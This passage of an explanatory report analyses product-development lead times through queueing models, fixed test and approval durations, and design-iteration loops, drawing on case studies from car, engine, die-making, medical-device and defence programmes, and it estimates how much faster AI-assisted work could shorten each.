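For the simulation engineer, u/(1−u) is 12.3 and a batch takes 0.5 + 2 × 1.6 = 3.7 hours. Work times vary proportionally less for pairs than for single changes, because a long task and a short one partly cancel out. Loch and Terwiesch give 0.5 as the squared coefficient of variation for a batch of two. The gaps between complete pairs even out in the same way, so the first term is ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The wait is 0.5 × 12.3 × 3.7 = 22.8 hours. Adding the 3.7 hours of work gives 26.5 hours, close to the 25 in the table.

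Small changes in the workload make a large difference to the wait here. Loch and Terwiesch's description of the process puts simulation at 90 minutes per change, but their utilisation figure is based on 1.6 hours, or 96 minutes. With 90 minutes, utilisation would be 87.5 per cent and the wait would be 12.3 hours, more than ten hours shorter.

"Spare" time in this model can include background work. Loch and Terwiesch point out that engineers always have some, such as developing new ideas, and that it does no harm as long as they can put it aside when something urgent arrives. An engineer can therefore be busy all day and still have low utilisation as the model defines it.

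### Halving the work

Suppose that everyone in the model works twice as fast, perhaps with the help of AI. Processing and set-up times halve, but changes arrive at the same rate and the project manager still decides on them once a week. Simulation now takes 0.8 hours per change and preparing the files takes 15 minutes. The engineer's utilisation falls to 46 per cent and a batch takes 1.85 hours, so the wait is

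0.5 × 0.4625/0.5375 × 1.85 = 0.8 hours

Halving the work cut the wait at this station from 22.8 hours to 0.8 hours. The formula is less accurate at low utilisation, but the wait is now so short that any error hardly affects the total.

The next table shows the same calculation for the whole process. The wait for the two climate-control engineers comes from the standard result for two people sharing a queue, and the purchaser's wait is calculated as if a week's changes all arrive together. These approximations make the total for the original process an hour more than the published 56 hours.

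| Average hours per change | Original process | Work halved | Work halved, twice as many changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-control engineers | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Simulation engineer | 26.5 | 2.6 | 13.3 |
| Wait for weekly meeting | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Purchaser | 7.9 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| Total | 57.1 | 27.6 | 42.3 |

Doubling everyone's speed roughly halves the total time because the simulation queue almost disappears. The wait for the meeting doesn't change, so its share of the total rises from 35 to 72 per cent. If the engineers could do all their work instantly, a change would still take 20 hours.

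These savings also depend on the number of changes staying the same. If it rises from 20 to 40 a week, the simulation engineer is back at 92.5 per cent utilisation and changes wait 11.4 hours before work starts, 14 times as long as at 20. At 42 a week, the wait is 31 hours, longer than in the original process, and at 44 the engineer can no longer keep up.

Engineers who can get a simulation result in an hour will probably ask for more simulations. Harvard Business Review's *Six Myths of Product Development* (2012) warns that managers start more work by reflex when they see idle time. The extra work may improve the product, but it uses up the spare capacity that kept the queue short.

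Loch and Terwiesch found that a company could save at least as much time by reorganising the same process. If the simulation engineer works up to two extra hours in busy weeks and goes home early in quiet ones, the average time at that station falls from 25 hours to 14. If the climate-control engineers prepare the simulation files, the time at the first two stations falls from 28 hours to 12, although the climate-control engineers become busier. If one manager analyses costs, approves changes on the spot and orders the parts, those steps take 10 hours instead of 28.

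Combining flexible hours, a shorter set-up and the single manager reduces the average from 56 hours to 20, and nine changes in ten finish within a working week. In this model, reorganising the process saves more time than doubling everyone's speed would. It may be harder in practice. For example, the company that Loch and Terwiesch studied didn't want to drop its accounting approval because it considered control over the cost of changes very important.

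### Projects that compete for the same engineers

The climate-control engineers in the real company also worked on other cars, and only about half of their time went to the one in the study. Several said they lost time whenever they had to get back into a project after working on another.

Adler, Mandelbaum and colleagues examined this problem for whole projects in *From Project to Process Management* (1995). Most planning tools treat a project as if it had its own engineers and equipment. But in many organisations, several projects need the same people at the same time, so a project can fall behind even if nothing goes wrong inside it. The researchers modelled a development organisation in which projects competed for engineering capacity, and their simulations produced the same kind of congestion as the climate-control model.

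Sharing an engineer between two projects can delay one without speeding up the other. For example, two projects might each need four weeks of one engineer's time. If the engineer finishes the first before starting the second, the projects are done at the end of weeks 4 and 8. If the engineer alternates between them every week, they are done at the end of weeks 7 and 8. Alternating delays the first project by three weeks, even if switching takes no time.

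According to Loch and Terwiesch, Adler and colleagues recommended training technicians to take over some of the engineers' work, limiting the number of projects under way, no longer rushing favoured projects at the expense of others, and tracking how long projects take. Adler's team's *Getting the Most out of Your Product Development Process* (1996) reports that leading manufacturers cut development time by 30 to 50 per cent by managing development as a process. These results come from successful companies, so others should probably expect smaller reductions.

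Limiting the number of open projects works because of *Little's law*, a basic result of queueing theory. On average, the time a job spends in a queue equals the number of jobs in the queue divided by the number that leave it per day. If the same staff keep finishing jobs at the same rate, halving the number of open jobs halves the average time each one takes. Jobs that haven't started still wait, but the company can choose among them later, with better information.

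The law also lets an analyst estimate waiting time without tracking each job. *The Impact of Cultural Change* (Beattie, Newnes and colleagues, 2023) describes a small British car maker where 104 drawings were waiting for a data check and the queue took 35 days, so the checkers must have been finishing about three drawings a day. Consultants then spent six weeks helping the company clear its backlog of changes. The queue shrank to fewer than 20 drawings and took three days, and the average time to process a change fell from 64 days to about 22.

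The consultants attribute the improvement to people and culture, because the company did not change its process or its software. But the consultants also ran meetings, coordinated the programme and screened every drawing before it reached the checkers, so the company had extra staff at its bottleneck. Three of the five authors worked for the consultancy. The case is good evidence that a company can shrink a queue quickly, but weak evidence about which measures shrank it.

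Most companies seem to leave their engineers little slack. In surveys cited in Harvard Business Review, managers on executive courses planned on average to use more than 98 per cent of their product-development capacity. The manufacturer 3M has long scheduled its developers at 85 per cent. u/(1−u) is 49 at 98 per cent and 5.7 at 85 per cent, so if the formula held exactly for whole departments, jobs at the average company would wait almost nine times as long as at 3M. The difference is probably smaller, because departments can put some work aside.

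### Four causes of waiting

The amount of waiting that faster thinking could remove depends on what the jobs are waiting for. Kato recorded 13 reasons why work sat idle, which fit into four broader groups.

| What the job is waiting for | Example | Effect of faster thinking |
|---|---|---|
| A busy person | A change in the simulation engineer's queue | Direct, and often more than proportional |
| Missing information | A task that stops because its specification is unclear | Direct, if someone can work out the answer |
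| A part or test rig | Software that nobody can test until a circuit board arrives | Little or none |
| A date in the calendar | An approval that has to wait for Thursday's meeting | None |

A job waiting for a busy person gains the most, as in the simulation engineer's queue. But engineers are often busy with non-technical work. Those at the British car maker estimated that late in the programme, up to 77 per cent of their time went on planning, meetings, data entry, chasing colleagues and other such tasks. A tool that only made their calculations faster would leave most of their workload unchanged. An AI system that also handled the paperwork could shorten the queue considerably.

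*Missing information* is harder to classify, because someone may have to build or test something to get it. Kato counted waiting for hardware prototypes as waiting for information, since the software engineers needed the prototypes to find out whether their programs would run on the hardware. In one case, a test waited 54 days because the hardware team had to redesign a defective component. Faster engineers could have shortened the redesign, but not the time it took to make the new component.

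On the project with the most idle work, two of Kato's reasons accounted for about two-thirds of the idle time: engineers had switched to a more urgent task on the same project, or they were waiting for information from another task. Faster thinking might not remove all of this waiting, because waiting for information included waiting for prototypes to be built as well as for answers that someone could have worked out.

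A job can wait a long time for a *part or test rig* even if the test itself is short. At a pharmaceutical company described in Harvard Business Review, scientists waited three to four months for the results of animal tests that took little more than a week. The company judged its testing department by how efficiently it used its resources, so the department kept utilisation high. The waiting formula applies to rigs and laboratories as well as to people. Faster scientists would have made this queue longer by sending more compounds for testing. To shorten the queue, the company needed more testing capacity, fewer compounds or a different target for the department.

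The last group consists of waits for a *calendar date*, such as a weekly meeting, the next working day or the end of a regulator's fixed review period. Waits for meetings are usually the easiest to shorten, since a company can hold meetings more often or let a manager approve small changes at any time.

Recent data from the car industry shows how much two of these causes can matter. *Investigation into the efficiency of a PLM system* (Kåreby, 2025) examined 166 engineering change requests at Zeekr Technology, a research and development centre of the Chinese car group Geely. Engineers there handle requests in a product-lifecycle management (PLM) system, software that stores product data and routes it for approval. Some requests alter the *bill of materials*, the list of parts in a product. Others depend on a separate *product change request*, which must reach a certain stage before the engineers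 can finish. The times in the next table include nights and weekends.

| Type of request | Number | Median time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44 | 4.4 hours | 2.0 days |
| Alters the bill of materials | 43 | 1.1 days | 2.3 days |
| Depends on a product change request | 41 | 8.2 days | 17.3 days |
| Both | 38 | 10.3 days | 12.6 days |

Requests that depended on a product change request took far longer. In the third group, final approval by the person who wrote the change took an average of 12 of the 17.3 days. Employees told Kåreby that work at this step often stopped because the product change request wasn't ready. A few extreme cases raise the average, but the median for the step was still more than three days. Most of this time is spent waiting for missing information, although the records don't show whether the product change request was waiting for a decision, a test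 or a part.

Many of the unusually long steps lasted about 24 or 72 hours, often just after a request had passed from one person to another. Kåreby attributes this to someone finishing a step at the end of the day or on a Friday, and the next person not looking at it until the next morning or the following Monday. An AI system that worked through the night could avoid such a gap if it handled the next step itself, but the request would still wait whenever the next step needed a person.

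Kåreby concludes that the system's records don't represent the actual work. The software starts timing a step as soon as the previous one ends and counts all the time until the step is finished, including weekends. An approval that took ten minutes on Monday morning can look like three days of work. To separate touch time from waiting, the company would also have to record when people start and stop working.

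Asking people for estimates introduces a different error. Engineers know that some jobs take much longer than average, and they don't want to miss a promised date, so Loch and Terwiesch expect them to quote a time they could meet in nine cases out of ten. If everyone in a sequence of steps does this, the total estimate will be much too long, because it is very unlikely that every step will go badly on the same job.

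Even accurate records can mislead when a job is waiting for two things at once. In the climate-control model, the change waits for both the cost analyst and the weekly meeting, so a faster analyst would save no time. Whoever studies the records should assign the delay to whatever arrived last, then check what the job would have waited for next without that cause.

The pump spent six of its ten weeks of waiting in the toolroom's queue, until the toolmaker and the machines were free. For the other four, its file sat at the safety laboratory, presumably because the reviewers there were busy. The pump's own engineers could not have shortened either wait by thinking faster. But if the reviewers could read files twice as fast, the four weeks might shrink to a few days, as long as the laboratory didn't take on twice as many files.

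## Which build, test and approval times are fixed

If the pump's housing had never cracked, the company would still have spent 23 weeks building pumps, testing them and getting them approved. Some of that time is a *fixed duration*, which is set by a physical process, a required test length or a rule, and can't be shortened by faster thinking. The rest is removable delay, such as the six weeks the mould spent in the toolroom's queue.

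### Using the fastest organisation as a limit

To find the fixed part of a job, an analyst can start by listing what would still take time if everyone were available and already knew everything they needed to. A machine would still have to cut the pump's mould, and the rig would still have to run for 1,000 hours. But nobody would have to wait for the toolmaker, look up a tolerance or correct a faulty cutting program.

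Putting numbers on the list is harder, because people who have always done a job in ten weeks may believe that it needs ten weeks. A good check is to compare organisations that do the same physical job. If one toolmaker delivers a mould in ten weeks and another delivers the same mould in five, making it cannot require more than five. The fixed time is probably shorter still, because the faster toolmaker will have queues and mistakes too.

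The check works only if the jobs are the same. The faster shop may have an easier part to make, a better machine or a customer that does some of the work, or it may start counting the time later.

According to McKinsey's *Racing to EV production*, Chinese electric-vehicle makers launch new models in about 24 months, while mass-market car makers take up to 45. The fixed build, test and approval times on the critical path of the Chinese programmes must therefore fit within about 24 months. A company that takes 45 months could cut at least 21 of them if its cars need the same tools, tests and approvals. But a petrol car for several continents may well need more of each than an electric car for China, so it is safer to compare the time taken for a single job, such as making one set of tools.

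### Press dies for car bodies

Clark suggested that the dies that press sheet metal into body panels may take about the same time to make for any car, but that time varies from shop to shop. The Center for Automotive Research's *A Collaborative Business Model for the Tool and Die Industry* (2002) compared four American die shops with two Japanese ones. A shop designs the die and buys a rough casting of it. Machinists cut the casting to shape, and fitters add the smaller parts. In *tryout*, the shop presses trial panels, measures them, corrects the die and presses more panels.

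| Average time (weeks) | American shops | Japanese shops |
|---|---|---|
| Die design | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Patterns and castings | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Machining and assembly | 16.4 | 6.4 |
| Tryout | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| Total | 34.4 | 19.5 |

The Japanese shops took 57 per cent as long overall, even though they spent slightly longer on design. Almost all of the difference came from machining, assembly and tryout, which look like the most physical parts of the job.

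Few of the reasons the Center for Automotive Research gives involve machine speed. Japanese dies had fewer pieces to assemble. Workers packed the screws, hoses and other standard parts for each die in advance, so fitters had them all when they started. Japanese car makers also designed simpler panels and changed them less often while the shop was making the die.

Tryout was shorter at Japanese companies partly because of their customers' rules for accepting a die. American companies usually corrected the die until every measured dimension of the panel met a statistical limit. Japanese companies used *functional build*, in which the customer accepts a die if its panels fit together into an acceptable car body, even if some dimensions are off. American shops may therefore have spent weeks recutting dies just to satisfy an acceptance rule.

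Japanese shops took 14.3 weeks to cast, machine, assemble and try out a set of dies, so these steps should need no more than that. American shops took 29.8 weeks, so more than half of their time looks avoidable.

The bound for American dies is probably higher than 14.3 weeks, because the Japanese shops' panels were simpler. The Japanese shops also did more of the tryout at the customer's factory, in the press that would later make the panels, so the 2.8 weeks may not include all of it. The comparison is based on only six shops.

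The castings illustrate another limit of the method. Every shop bought them from outside, and they took five or six weeks in both countries. That doesn't prove the time is fixed, because foundries in both countries might have had queues of similar length. Comparing organisations that do the same job reveals removable time only where their times differ, so it can miss delays that they share.

Some machine time is spent waiting for programming. The Center for Automotive Research cites a survey of about 50 tool and die shops in Europe and South America, in which dies at the best shops spent up to 60 per cent less time on the machine tools. Those shops wrote the cutting programs beforehand, while elsewhere a die could sit on the machine until somebody finished programming it. Faster programming would shorten that wait, but it would shorten the cutting only if the new program also removed the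 metal more quickly.

The gap between Japanese and Western companies is smaller over a longer stretch of the programme. Nobeoka and Fujimoto (2004), in *製品開発の組織能力* ("Organisational Capability in Product Development"), extended the car study of Clark and colleagues to 74 projects. They measured the time from casting the die for a car's side panel, one of the slowest dies to make, to the car's first sale. Japanese companies took 16 to 17 months and Western companies took 24, but these times include the launch as well as die-making.

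Even 16 months was not a minimum. Japanese companies wanted to settle a car's styling as late as possible to match current taste, so they had a reason to keep shortening the work that followed. By the late 1990s, a group of projects took about 20 months from styling approval to first sale. In later interviews, Nobeoka and Fujimoto learned of several simpler projects that took about 15. If those companies cast their side-panel dies after approving the styling, as they normally would, the time from casting to first sale was less than 15 months.

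Clark and Fujimoto (1989) also found, in *Lead Time in Automobile Product Development*, that engineering lead time depended on both organisational capability and how new the production process was. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the best companies applied their manufacturing expertise to prototypes, pilot runs and die-making. A prototype shop can have the same late drawings, missing parts and queues as a die shop, so the same check applies.

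Stricter rules can add physical work without lengthening the programme. The average project in Nobeoka and Fujimoto's sample built 83 prototype cars in the early 1990s and 188 in the late 1990s, an increase they link to tighter crash-safety and environmental standards. Western companies accounted for much of the increase, but Japanese companies faced stricter standards too. Their average lead time, adjusted for the type of car, still fell from about 50 months to 45. Doubling the number of prototypes need not double the time, because companies can build and crash many of them in parallel.

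### Why some tests have a set length

Other tests take a long time no matter how many products the company builds. A *fatigue* test loads a part repeatedly until it cracks or reaches a target number of cycles. An *endurance* test runs a product for a set time, and an *environmental* test exposes it to conditions such as heat, damp, vibration or salt. These tests are slow because the damage builds up with time or use. If a bracket has to survive ten million load cycles and the machine applies 20 a second, the test takes nearly six days.

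Regulators and industry bodies set fixed durations for some tests. US aviation regulations require a new type of aircraft engine to run for at least 150 hours in an endurance test, one of many tests in a long certification process. JESD47, the chip industry's standard for qualifying new products, calls for running chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, on top of the many weeks it takes to fabricate them.

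Running the test is often only part of the test phase. An engine can complete 150 hours of running in just over six days. If a company's endurance phase takes three months, the other twelve weeks must be spent on work such as waiting for a test cell, mounting the engine, repairing instruments and inspecting parts. Faster thinking could shorten some of this, such as finding out why a sensor has failed.

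The required length may also come from statistics. Suppose that pumps fail at random, at a constant average rate, and the company wants to show that they run for at least M hours between failures on average. If it tests several pumps and none fails, it can claim this with confidence C once their combined running time reaches

T = −M ln(1 − C)

For 10,000 hours between failures and 90 per cent confidence, the total running time T is about 23,000 hours. One pump would take more than two and a half years to run that long, but 23 pumps side by side would take about 1,000 hours each. The company can therefore save calendar time by buying more rigs.

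Running 23,000 pumps for an hour each would also satisfy the formula, but that test would miss a seal that wears out after 800 hours. The formula assumes that an old pump is no more likely to fail than a new one, which isn't true of pumps that wear. At least some pumps have to run long enough for wear to appear.

### When a faster test is valid

*Accelerated testing* makes damage build up sooner. The simplest way is to leave out idle time. If customers run a pump for two hours a day, a rig that never stops can reproduce ten years of use in ten months. Engineers can also raise the load, the voltage or the temperature.

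For damage caused by a chemical reaction, they often calculate the effect of temperature with the Arrhenius equation:

AF = exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

AF is the acceleration factor, the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing represents. T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin. E is the *activation energy*, which measures how strongly the reaction depends on temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin.

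Suppose a chip normally runs at 55°C and is tested at 125°C. If its activation energy, E, is 0.7 electronvolts, the chip ages about 78 times faster in the test, so 1,000 hours represent almost nine years of use. If E is 0.5, the factor is 22 and the same test represents about two and a half years. An engineer who overestimates E could approve a chip that fails while customers are still using it.

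The test is therefore valid only if engineers know how much faster the damage builds up, and if the harsher conditions cause the same kind of failure as normal use. Hotter water might age the pump's rubber seal realistically up to a certain temperature, above which the plastic housing softens and fails in a way that no customer would see. Leaving out idle time can also mislead, because pumps can rust while they sit unused in damp air.

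Engineers usually have to test at several stress levels to find out how stress and lifetime are related, so accelerated testing saves less time on the first product of its kind. Better reasoning could still save a lot of time. For example, someone who understands exactly how a seal fails might design a valid test that takes one week instead of six. But if a regulation specifies the six-week test, the regulator has to accept the substitute first.

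### Physical testing at two British manufacturers

Tahera, Eckert and Earl's *Highlighting the Importance of Testing in the Product Development Process* (2015) draws on 18 interviews at a British diesel engine maker and compares the findings with practice at a forklift truck maker. Both companies started physical tests early and repeated them in at least three rounds, whereas textbook models tend to put testing near the end.

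The engine company first tests new parts in an engine that still has some old ones, which its engineers call a *mule*, to show that the technology can perform as required. In the next round, it checks the detailed design before paying for expensive production tools. In the last round, it tests the intended product for reliability and durability, and usually runs the tests that regulators require. Each round starts with performance and emissions tests, and mechanical durability tests follow.

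A senior engineer estimated that testing accounted for about 55 per cent of research and development spending on a new range of engines, materials for about 30 per cent, and design and engineering for 15 per cent. These are shares of cost, not calendar time, but they suggest that faster design work would not change most of the company's development work unless the designers also needed fewer tests.

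Long physical tests and slow deliveries of parts often meant that one round of testing was still running when the next had to start, so engineers went on designing without the results. Tahera and colleagues found that this created uncertainty and could delay the whole process. If a part failed, its redesign could affect connected parts and invalidate tests those parts had already passed. Major changes required new physical tests of the whole system.

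Even if each endurance test has a fixed length, the forklift company has some control over how many it runs. One of its engineers described a product with 20 or 30 variants, of which the company might build three or four and approve the rest by simulation, once the simulation had matched the real trucks.

### What happens during an approval

Approval time has several parts, which an analyst should record separately. The company prepares its documents, the documents wait in a queue, reviewers assess them, and the company answers the reviewers' questions. A rule may also set a required period, such as a minimum time for public comments. Only this required period is fixed in the same sense as a 1,000-hour test.

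GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (2015) surveyed the managers of 24 major American weapon programmes about their most recent *milestone*, a decision to let a programme begin full engineering development or production. On average, a programme took more than two years and 5,600 staff days just to complete the documents for that decision.

A programme had to meet up to 49 information requirements, on matters such as its acquisition strategy and test plans. Each took about a year on average, with about half of that time spent preparing the information and half reviewing it.

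The 5,600 staff days come to about 114 for each of the 49 requirements. Half a year has about 125 working days, so preparing the information for one requirement took nearly half a year of one person's work. This is only a rough guide, because some requirements didn't apply to every programme and several people may have shared the work. But it suggests that the preparation half contained a lot of real work, which an AI system could speed up if the underlying facts and test results already existed.

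Much less is certain about the review half. It could involve up to 56 organisations at eight levels of the Defense Department, and most programme managers felt that the reviews added high value to only 10 per cent of the documents. The 5,600 days don't include the reviewers' labour, because programme offices have no data on it. The survey therefore can't separate the time reviewers spent reading from the time documents spent waiting. Review takes about six months per requirement, so faster preparation alone couldn't bring the total below that.

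GAO asked programme managers, who have reason to dislike paperwork, and also officials above them, including those in the Pentagon offices that take part in milestone decisions. On average, these senior officials considered only about half of the requirements highly valuable. GAO also reports that programme results had not improved significantly as oversight increased, though this doesn't prove that any particular review was useless.

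Engineers can keep designing while their colleagues write a test plan, so two years of paperwork does not necessarily delay a programme by two years. To count the paperwork as lost time, an analyst would have to show that the programme was ready for the next phase and waiting for the decision.

Comparison with the fastest organisations suggests that much of the process could be removed. The F-16 fighter programme, some classified programmes and five commercial companies all used fewer documents and reviews, although the companies' products were often less complex than weapons. The 2015 figures may also be out of date. The Defense Department agreed to look for requirements it could drop, and GAO later reviewed several reforms, including a reorganisation of the department's oversight offices.

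### The clock at a medical-device regulator

The published review time for a medical device can leave out the time the company spends answering questions. The most common route through the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the *510(k)* process, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA aims to decide 95 per cent of these applications within 90 days, but it stops counting while it waits for any further information its reviewers request, and the maker has up to 180 days to reply. A maker could therefore wait 270 days for a decision that still meets the 90-day target.

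The FDA can decide in fewer than 90 days and the maker can reply in fewer than 180, so neither period is fixed. How quickly the maker can reply depends on the question. An engineer might write a missing explanation in an afternoon, but if the reviewers want a new 1,000-hour durability test, the answer will take at least six weeks. A company that foresaw the question could have started the test months earlier, while preparing the application.

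### Defence programmes in a hurry

Governments sometimes try to remove as much delay as they can. *Assessment of Accelerated Acquisition of Defense Programs* (Van Atta, Kneece and Lippitz, 2016), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, examines how long the Defense Department takes to buy and field new equipment. It looks closely at eleven accelerated programmes, including the F-117A stealth aircraft, the Predator drone and the Mine-Resistant Ambush-Protected vehicle (MRAP). Such programmes have been fairly rare, and most happened during conflicts.

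The eleven did not all save time in the same way. Van Atta and colleagues class the Predator as early fielding, in which the armed forces start using equipment before its development is complete and improve it in stages. Early fielding gets useful equipment to the front sooner, but it doesn't show that the full development could have taken less time.

The MRAP programme was fast partly because it didn't wait for all the test results. According to DefenceTalk, it had delivered 9,121 vehicles by May 2008, but testing was still not quite complete in July. The tests still took their full time, but troops didn't have to wait for them to finish before receiving vehicles. A company that sells pacemakers could not deliver them before testing was complete.

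The MRAP programme used only proven technology. It was the Defense Department's highest priority, which gave it better access to scarce materials, and Congress paid for most of its $22.7 billion cost through supplementary budgets. Other programmes could also use proven technology, but DefenceTalk notes that they can't realistically get the same priority or extra money. The MRAP's speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast an ordinary programme, which has to queue for materials, can go.

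### Recording the fixed time as a range

Some of the time that companies call physical or regulatory is neither. Coordination and paperwork took up many of the weeks that American shops spent on dies, and much of the two years that weapon programmes spent on milestone documents. A 1,000-hour test, however, does take 1,000 hours unless a shorter test is valid and the regulator accepts it.

An analyst seldom knows exactly how much of a job's time is fixed, so it is better to record a low and a high figure. The low figure is the time the process itself has to run, including any required test hours and any mandatory period. Machine logs and regulations are good sources for it. The high figure is the fastest time any organisation has taken to do the same job. If no comparable organisation exists, the analyst can take the job's own lead time and subtract only the waiting that dated records prove.

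The next table does this for the pump, leaving out the rework. The low and high figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Job | Actual time (weeks) | Fixed part, low | Fixed part, high | Source of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the housing mould | 10 | 1.5 | 3 | Cutting hours; another toolmaker's delivery time |
| Mould housings, assemble pumps | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Machine cycle times; the company's fastest earlier build |
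| Endurance test | 6 | 6 | 6 | Required 1,000 hours |
| Safety certification | 5 | 0 | 2 | No mandatory period; the fastest laboratory |
| Total | 23 | 8 | 12 | |

Of the 23 weeks, 8 to 12 are fixed and the other 11 to 15 could be removed. Faster thinking wouldn't remove all of those 11 to 15 weeks, because they include the six weeks the mould spends in the toolroom's queue.

The analyst should also note how each figure could be wrong. If the other toolmaker's mould was simpler, the upper figure of 3 weeks should be higher. If the cutting program was inefficient, the lower figure of 1.5 weeks should be lower, because a better program would cut the same steel in fewer hours.

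Safety certification has the widest range in the table, but that range may be the easiest to narrow, because the company could ask the laboratory how long its reviewers spent on the file.

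## Counting design-build-test cycles

The pump's endurance test takes 1,000 hours, and the company had to run it twice because the housing cracked. When a test can't be shortened, the only way left to save time is to need fewer runs.

A design-build-test cycle has four steps. Engineers design something, build a version, run it, and analyse the results to decide what to change. Running and analysing are worth timing separately, because a run often has a fixed length while analysis is mostly thinking.

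If the cycles follow one another on the critical path, the time they take is

T = N × L

where N is the number of cycles and L is their average length, from the start of the design to the end of the analysis. The pump's first cycle took 24 weeks, with 6 for design, 12 for building and 6 for testing. The second took only 9, because the mould already existed and needed just one correction. N is therefore 2, L is 16.5 and T is 33 weeks. Safety certification accounts for the other five.

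A planner who relies on the average might expect a third cycle to take 16.5 weeks, when another small correction would probably take about nine. Recording the length of each cycle is better.

Cycles that run in parallel count as one. If pump engineers print three impellers and test them together, they try three designs in the time of one cycle. Building and testing them one at a time takes three times as long, but the engineers can use the first result to choose the second impeller's blade angle.

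### What to count

Engineers use several kinds of trial, and each gives a different count.

| Unit | Typical time for one | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Full prototype | Weeks or months | Companies build many copies of one design |
| Partial prototype, such as an impeller in a tank | Days or weeks | It doesn't show how the parts work together |
| Simulation run | Minutes to days | Hundreds of runs may answer one question |
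| Released revision of a drawing | Hours to weeks | Some revisions only correct a label |

A reasonable rule is to count a new cycle whenever engineers use a result to change the design and then try out the change. Crashing twenty identical cars in one month counts as one cycle. The average car project in the late 1990s built 188 prototypes but went through fewer than 188 cycles, because many of the prototypes shared a design. The British diesel engine maker's three rounds of physical testing are closer to a true count of cycles.

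Simulated and physical cycles also need separate totals. If a team ran 400 simulations and built two prototypes, a combined total of 402 cycles is not useful to a planner.

### Why tasks loop

Some cycles happen even if nobody makes a mistake, because two tasks each need the other's result. *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration* (Smith and Eppinger, 1995) uses a simplified camera as an example. The designer of the body needs to know how big the shutter and film mechanism will be, but the designers of those parts need to know how much room the body has, so somebody has to start with a guess.

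Engineers can find such loops with a design structure matrix, a grid of task dependencies. *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development* (Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues, 1993) uses the matrix to look for a better order of work. For four of the camera's eight design tasks, the order is simple. Engineers can set the specifications before choosing the concept, and design the lens optics before the lens housing. The other four tasks, designing the shutter, viewfinder, body and film mechanism, form a block whose loops no reordering can remove.

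If each letter stands for the duration of one task, the camera takes

a + b + max{f(c, d, e, f), g + h}

The specifications (a) and the concept (b) come first. The block of four tasks and the lens work (g + h) then proceed in parallel, and the slower of the two determines how much longer the project takes. A critical-path chart can supply every part of the total time except the time for the block, which Smith and Eppinger write as an unknown function of its four task times.

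Real programmes can be much more tangled. In the chip programme that Ford and Sterman modelled, 13 of the 16 cells in a grid of the project's phases had marks. The grid also depends on how a company divides its work, so two companies designing the same product may have different loops.

### How much work a loop creates

Smith and Eppinger replace the marks with numbers. Each number is the fraction of its row's task that engineers have to redo after completing its column's task once.

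Suppose designing the pump's impeller from scratch forces the engineers to redo 50% of the housing design, and designing the housing from scratch forces them to redo 40% of the impeller design. They start by designing each part based on guesses about the other. The next table shows how much of each design they do in each pass.

| Pass | Housing | Impeller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
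| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| All later passes | 0.035 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.875 | 1.75 |

In pass 3, for example, the engineers redo 0.2 of the housing because they redid 0.4 of the impeller in pass 2, and half of 0.4 is 0.2. By the end they have designed the housing 1.875 times and the impeller 1.75 times.

For any number of tasks, the work in one pass follows from the work in the pass before:

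uₜ₊₁ = A uₜ

Here A is the grid of fractions and uₜ is a column listing how much of each task the engineers do in pass t. The first column, u₀, contains only ones, because everyone does their whole task once. Adding up all the passes gives the total work:

U = u₀ + A u₀ + A² u₀ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ u₀

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For two tasks with fractions a and b, the formula reduces to (1 + a)/(1 − ab) for one and (1 + b)/(1 − ab) for the other. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, these are 1.5/0.8 = 1.875 and 1.4/0.8 = 1.75.

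The total grows quickly as the tasks depend more on each other. If both fractions were 0.9, the engineers would design each part ten times. If both were 1, they would never finish, because every pass would create as much work as it completed. Smith and Eppinger interpret such a case as a design problem with no feasible solution, or one where the designers refuse to compromise. The company then has to change the specifications or give up.

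Larger loops can create a lot of work even when each link is fairly weak. The next table gives Smith and Eppinger's invented fractions for the camera.

| Fraction redone after a full pass of: | Shutter | Viewfinder | Body | Film mechanism | Times done in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutter | – | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Viewfinder | 0.3 | – | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Body | 0.1 | 0.3 | – | 0.5 | 3.6 |
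| Film mechanism | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | – | 2.4 |

Although no fraction is above a half, the engineers do the viewfinder almost four times. After the first few passes, the work shrinks by about a third each time. The exact factor, 0.674, is the largest *eigenvalue* of A, which measures how fast repeated multiplication by A makes the work grow or shrink. The work shrinks toward zero only if this eigenvalue is below 1.

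The formula assumes that engineers work on every task in the block in every pass, which is plausible for a small team in one room. It also assumes that rework is proportional to the work done in the previous pass and that the fractions never change. Smith and Eppinger admit that these last two assumptions are convenient for the mathematics and harder to defend with evidence. The company must also know its tasks and their links in advance, so the model suits a familiar product better than a new technology.

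Proportional rework is a particularly poor assumption for physical tests. An engineer who changes a fifth of a drawing may need a fifth of the original time, but a pump with one corrected wall still has to run for another 1,000 hours. If each of the first five passes required a full endurance test, the pump would spend 30 weeks on the rig, while the formula would allow time for fewer than two tests.

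### Brake design at General Motors

Smith and Eppinger applied the model to brakes at General Motors, where they spent several months talking to engineers and reading internal documents. An earlier study had already mapped more than 100 design parameters, such as the width of the rotor (the disc that the brake pads grip). Twenty-eight of these formed a single block of loops.

The engineers described how much each parameter depended on the others. Smith and Eppinger then turned the descriptions into fractions, with 0.5 for a strong link, 0.25 for a medium one and 0.05 for a weak one. According to the model, engineers would work out the car's deceleration rate 7.2 times, the required pedal force 5.9 times, and the space and attachment points for the brake drum only 1.06 times.

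The parameters that needed the most repetition mostly concerned stopping the car in a short distance without skidding. General Motors had a good computer simulation of this problem, so engineers could repeat the work quickly, and the repetition no longer added much to the schedule.

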